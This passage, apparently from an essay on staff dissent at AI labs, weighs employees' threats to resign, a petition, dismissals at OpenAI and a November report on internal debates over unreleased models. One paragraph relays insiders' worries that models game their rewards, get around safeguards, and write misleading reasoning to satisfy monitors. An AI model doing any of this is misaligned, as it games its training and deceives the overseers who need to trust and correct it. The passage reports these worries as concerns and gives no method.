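Hirschman was nearly as worried about people who stay too long. Writing during the Vietnam War, he observed that officials who opposed it seldom resigned, and could always tell themselves things would be worse without them. This excuse sounds better the more harm an organization can do. It closely resembles the frontier argument, but applies to one person's job instead of a company. An employee who finds it convincing has given up the threat of leaving, and managers who know this can hear the employee's objections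 without acting on them.

Anthropic's listing in November also affected this balance. Staff who can now afford to resign can threaten to leave more credibly, but they are also more likely to just leave.

### Staff who are easier to replace

Most employees do not have a pay package worth hundreds of millions of dollars or a rival lab waiting to hire them. A recruiter, a data labeller or a policy analyst might see something worrying, but their threat to resign would not change a release date. They also lack the protection that fame gives a well-known critic, whose dismissal a journalist is more likely to write about.

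The petition shows how far senior support can help such people. The July list includes a recruiter and several sales staff who signed openly alongside co-founders. Their employers had endorsed the position, though, so their signatures don't show that they could safely have taken a different one. Mowshowitz noticed that the signatures seemed concentrated among the industry's bigger names. The organizers may have approached those people first, or junior staff may have been more cautious.

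The three people OpenAI fired were not easy to replace. Korbak had helped write the company's safety strategy, and Wang had coined the term "pacing" that the petition made popular, according to the letter. However, they specialized in safety, and a lab may feel the loss of someone who makes its models more capable sooner than the loss of someone who studies whether they can be monitored. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, a less prominent colleague could reasonably conclude that seniority and a good record were not enough protection.

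Elite researchers may not stay scarce either. The petition's premise is that AI companies could be close to automating AI research. If they succeed, they will need fewer human researchers, or at least depend less on any one of them, and the threat to leave will lose much of its force. The staff best able to object to automating research therefore have most of their influence before the company does it. A right to a written answer or an independent review would not lose value in the same way.

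### Two dozen sources in November

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on November 24 on debates at Anthropic and OpenAI about models that neither company had released. More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates said that many employees no longer believed these models could be made safe enough for the public. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. The debates also covered whether to keep the most powerful models for internal use.

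The sources described two main technical worries. The first was that models trained by trial and error get better at gaming their rewards, including by getting around safeguards. The second was that the most advanced models write down less of their reasoning, or write a misleading version that satisfies the people monitoring them. Several employees told Mills that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profit first.

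Neither company dismissed the concern. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even when that was costly. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. That delay was a more expensive step than supporting a bill, but the spokesperson didn't say whether staff objections contributed to it.

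The article is good evidence that serious disagreement existed at both companies, including over whether to train such models at all, but poor evidence of how common that view was. Thirty people would be about 0.2 percent of the roughly 16,000 employees the two companies had on LinkedIn in July, and some of the sources may not have worked at either company. The number with access to unreleased models is unknown but much smaller, so 30 might be a large share of the people best placed to judge. Sources also tend to be people unhappy enough to talk, and several may have been describing the same few meetings.

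Mills's sources had confidentiality, not anonymity, since a reporter normally knows who they are. Critics had used their own names in July and September but no longer did so after the October dismissals. This may reflect a change of subject as well as fear. Coxon and Hubinger were giving opinions about AI in general, whereas Mills's sources were describing confidential models, which few employees would have done under their own names at any time. They talked to Mills less than eight weeks after OpenAI had fired people over sensitive information, which suggests that any chilling effect was incomplete.

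Speaking to a reporter also does not prove that the labs' internal channels had failed. Some sources may have raised the same points at work and lost the argument. Others may never have tried, or may have hoped that public attention would help colleagues who were still arguing. Getting warnings to executives sooner would help if they really were out of touch, but if they had heard the warnings and disagreed, only a reviewer with some power over the decision would make a difference.
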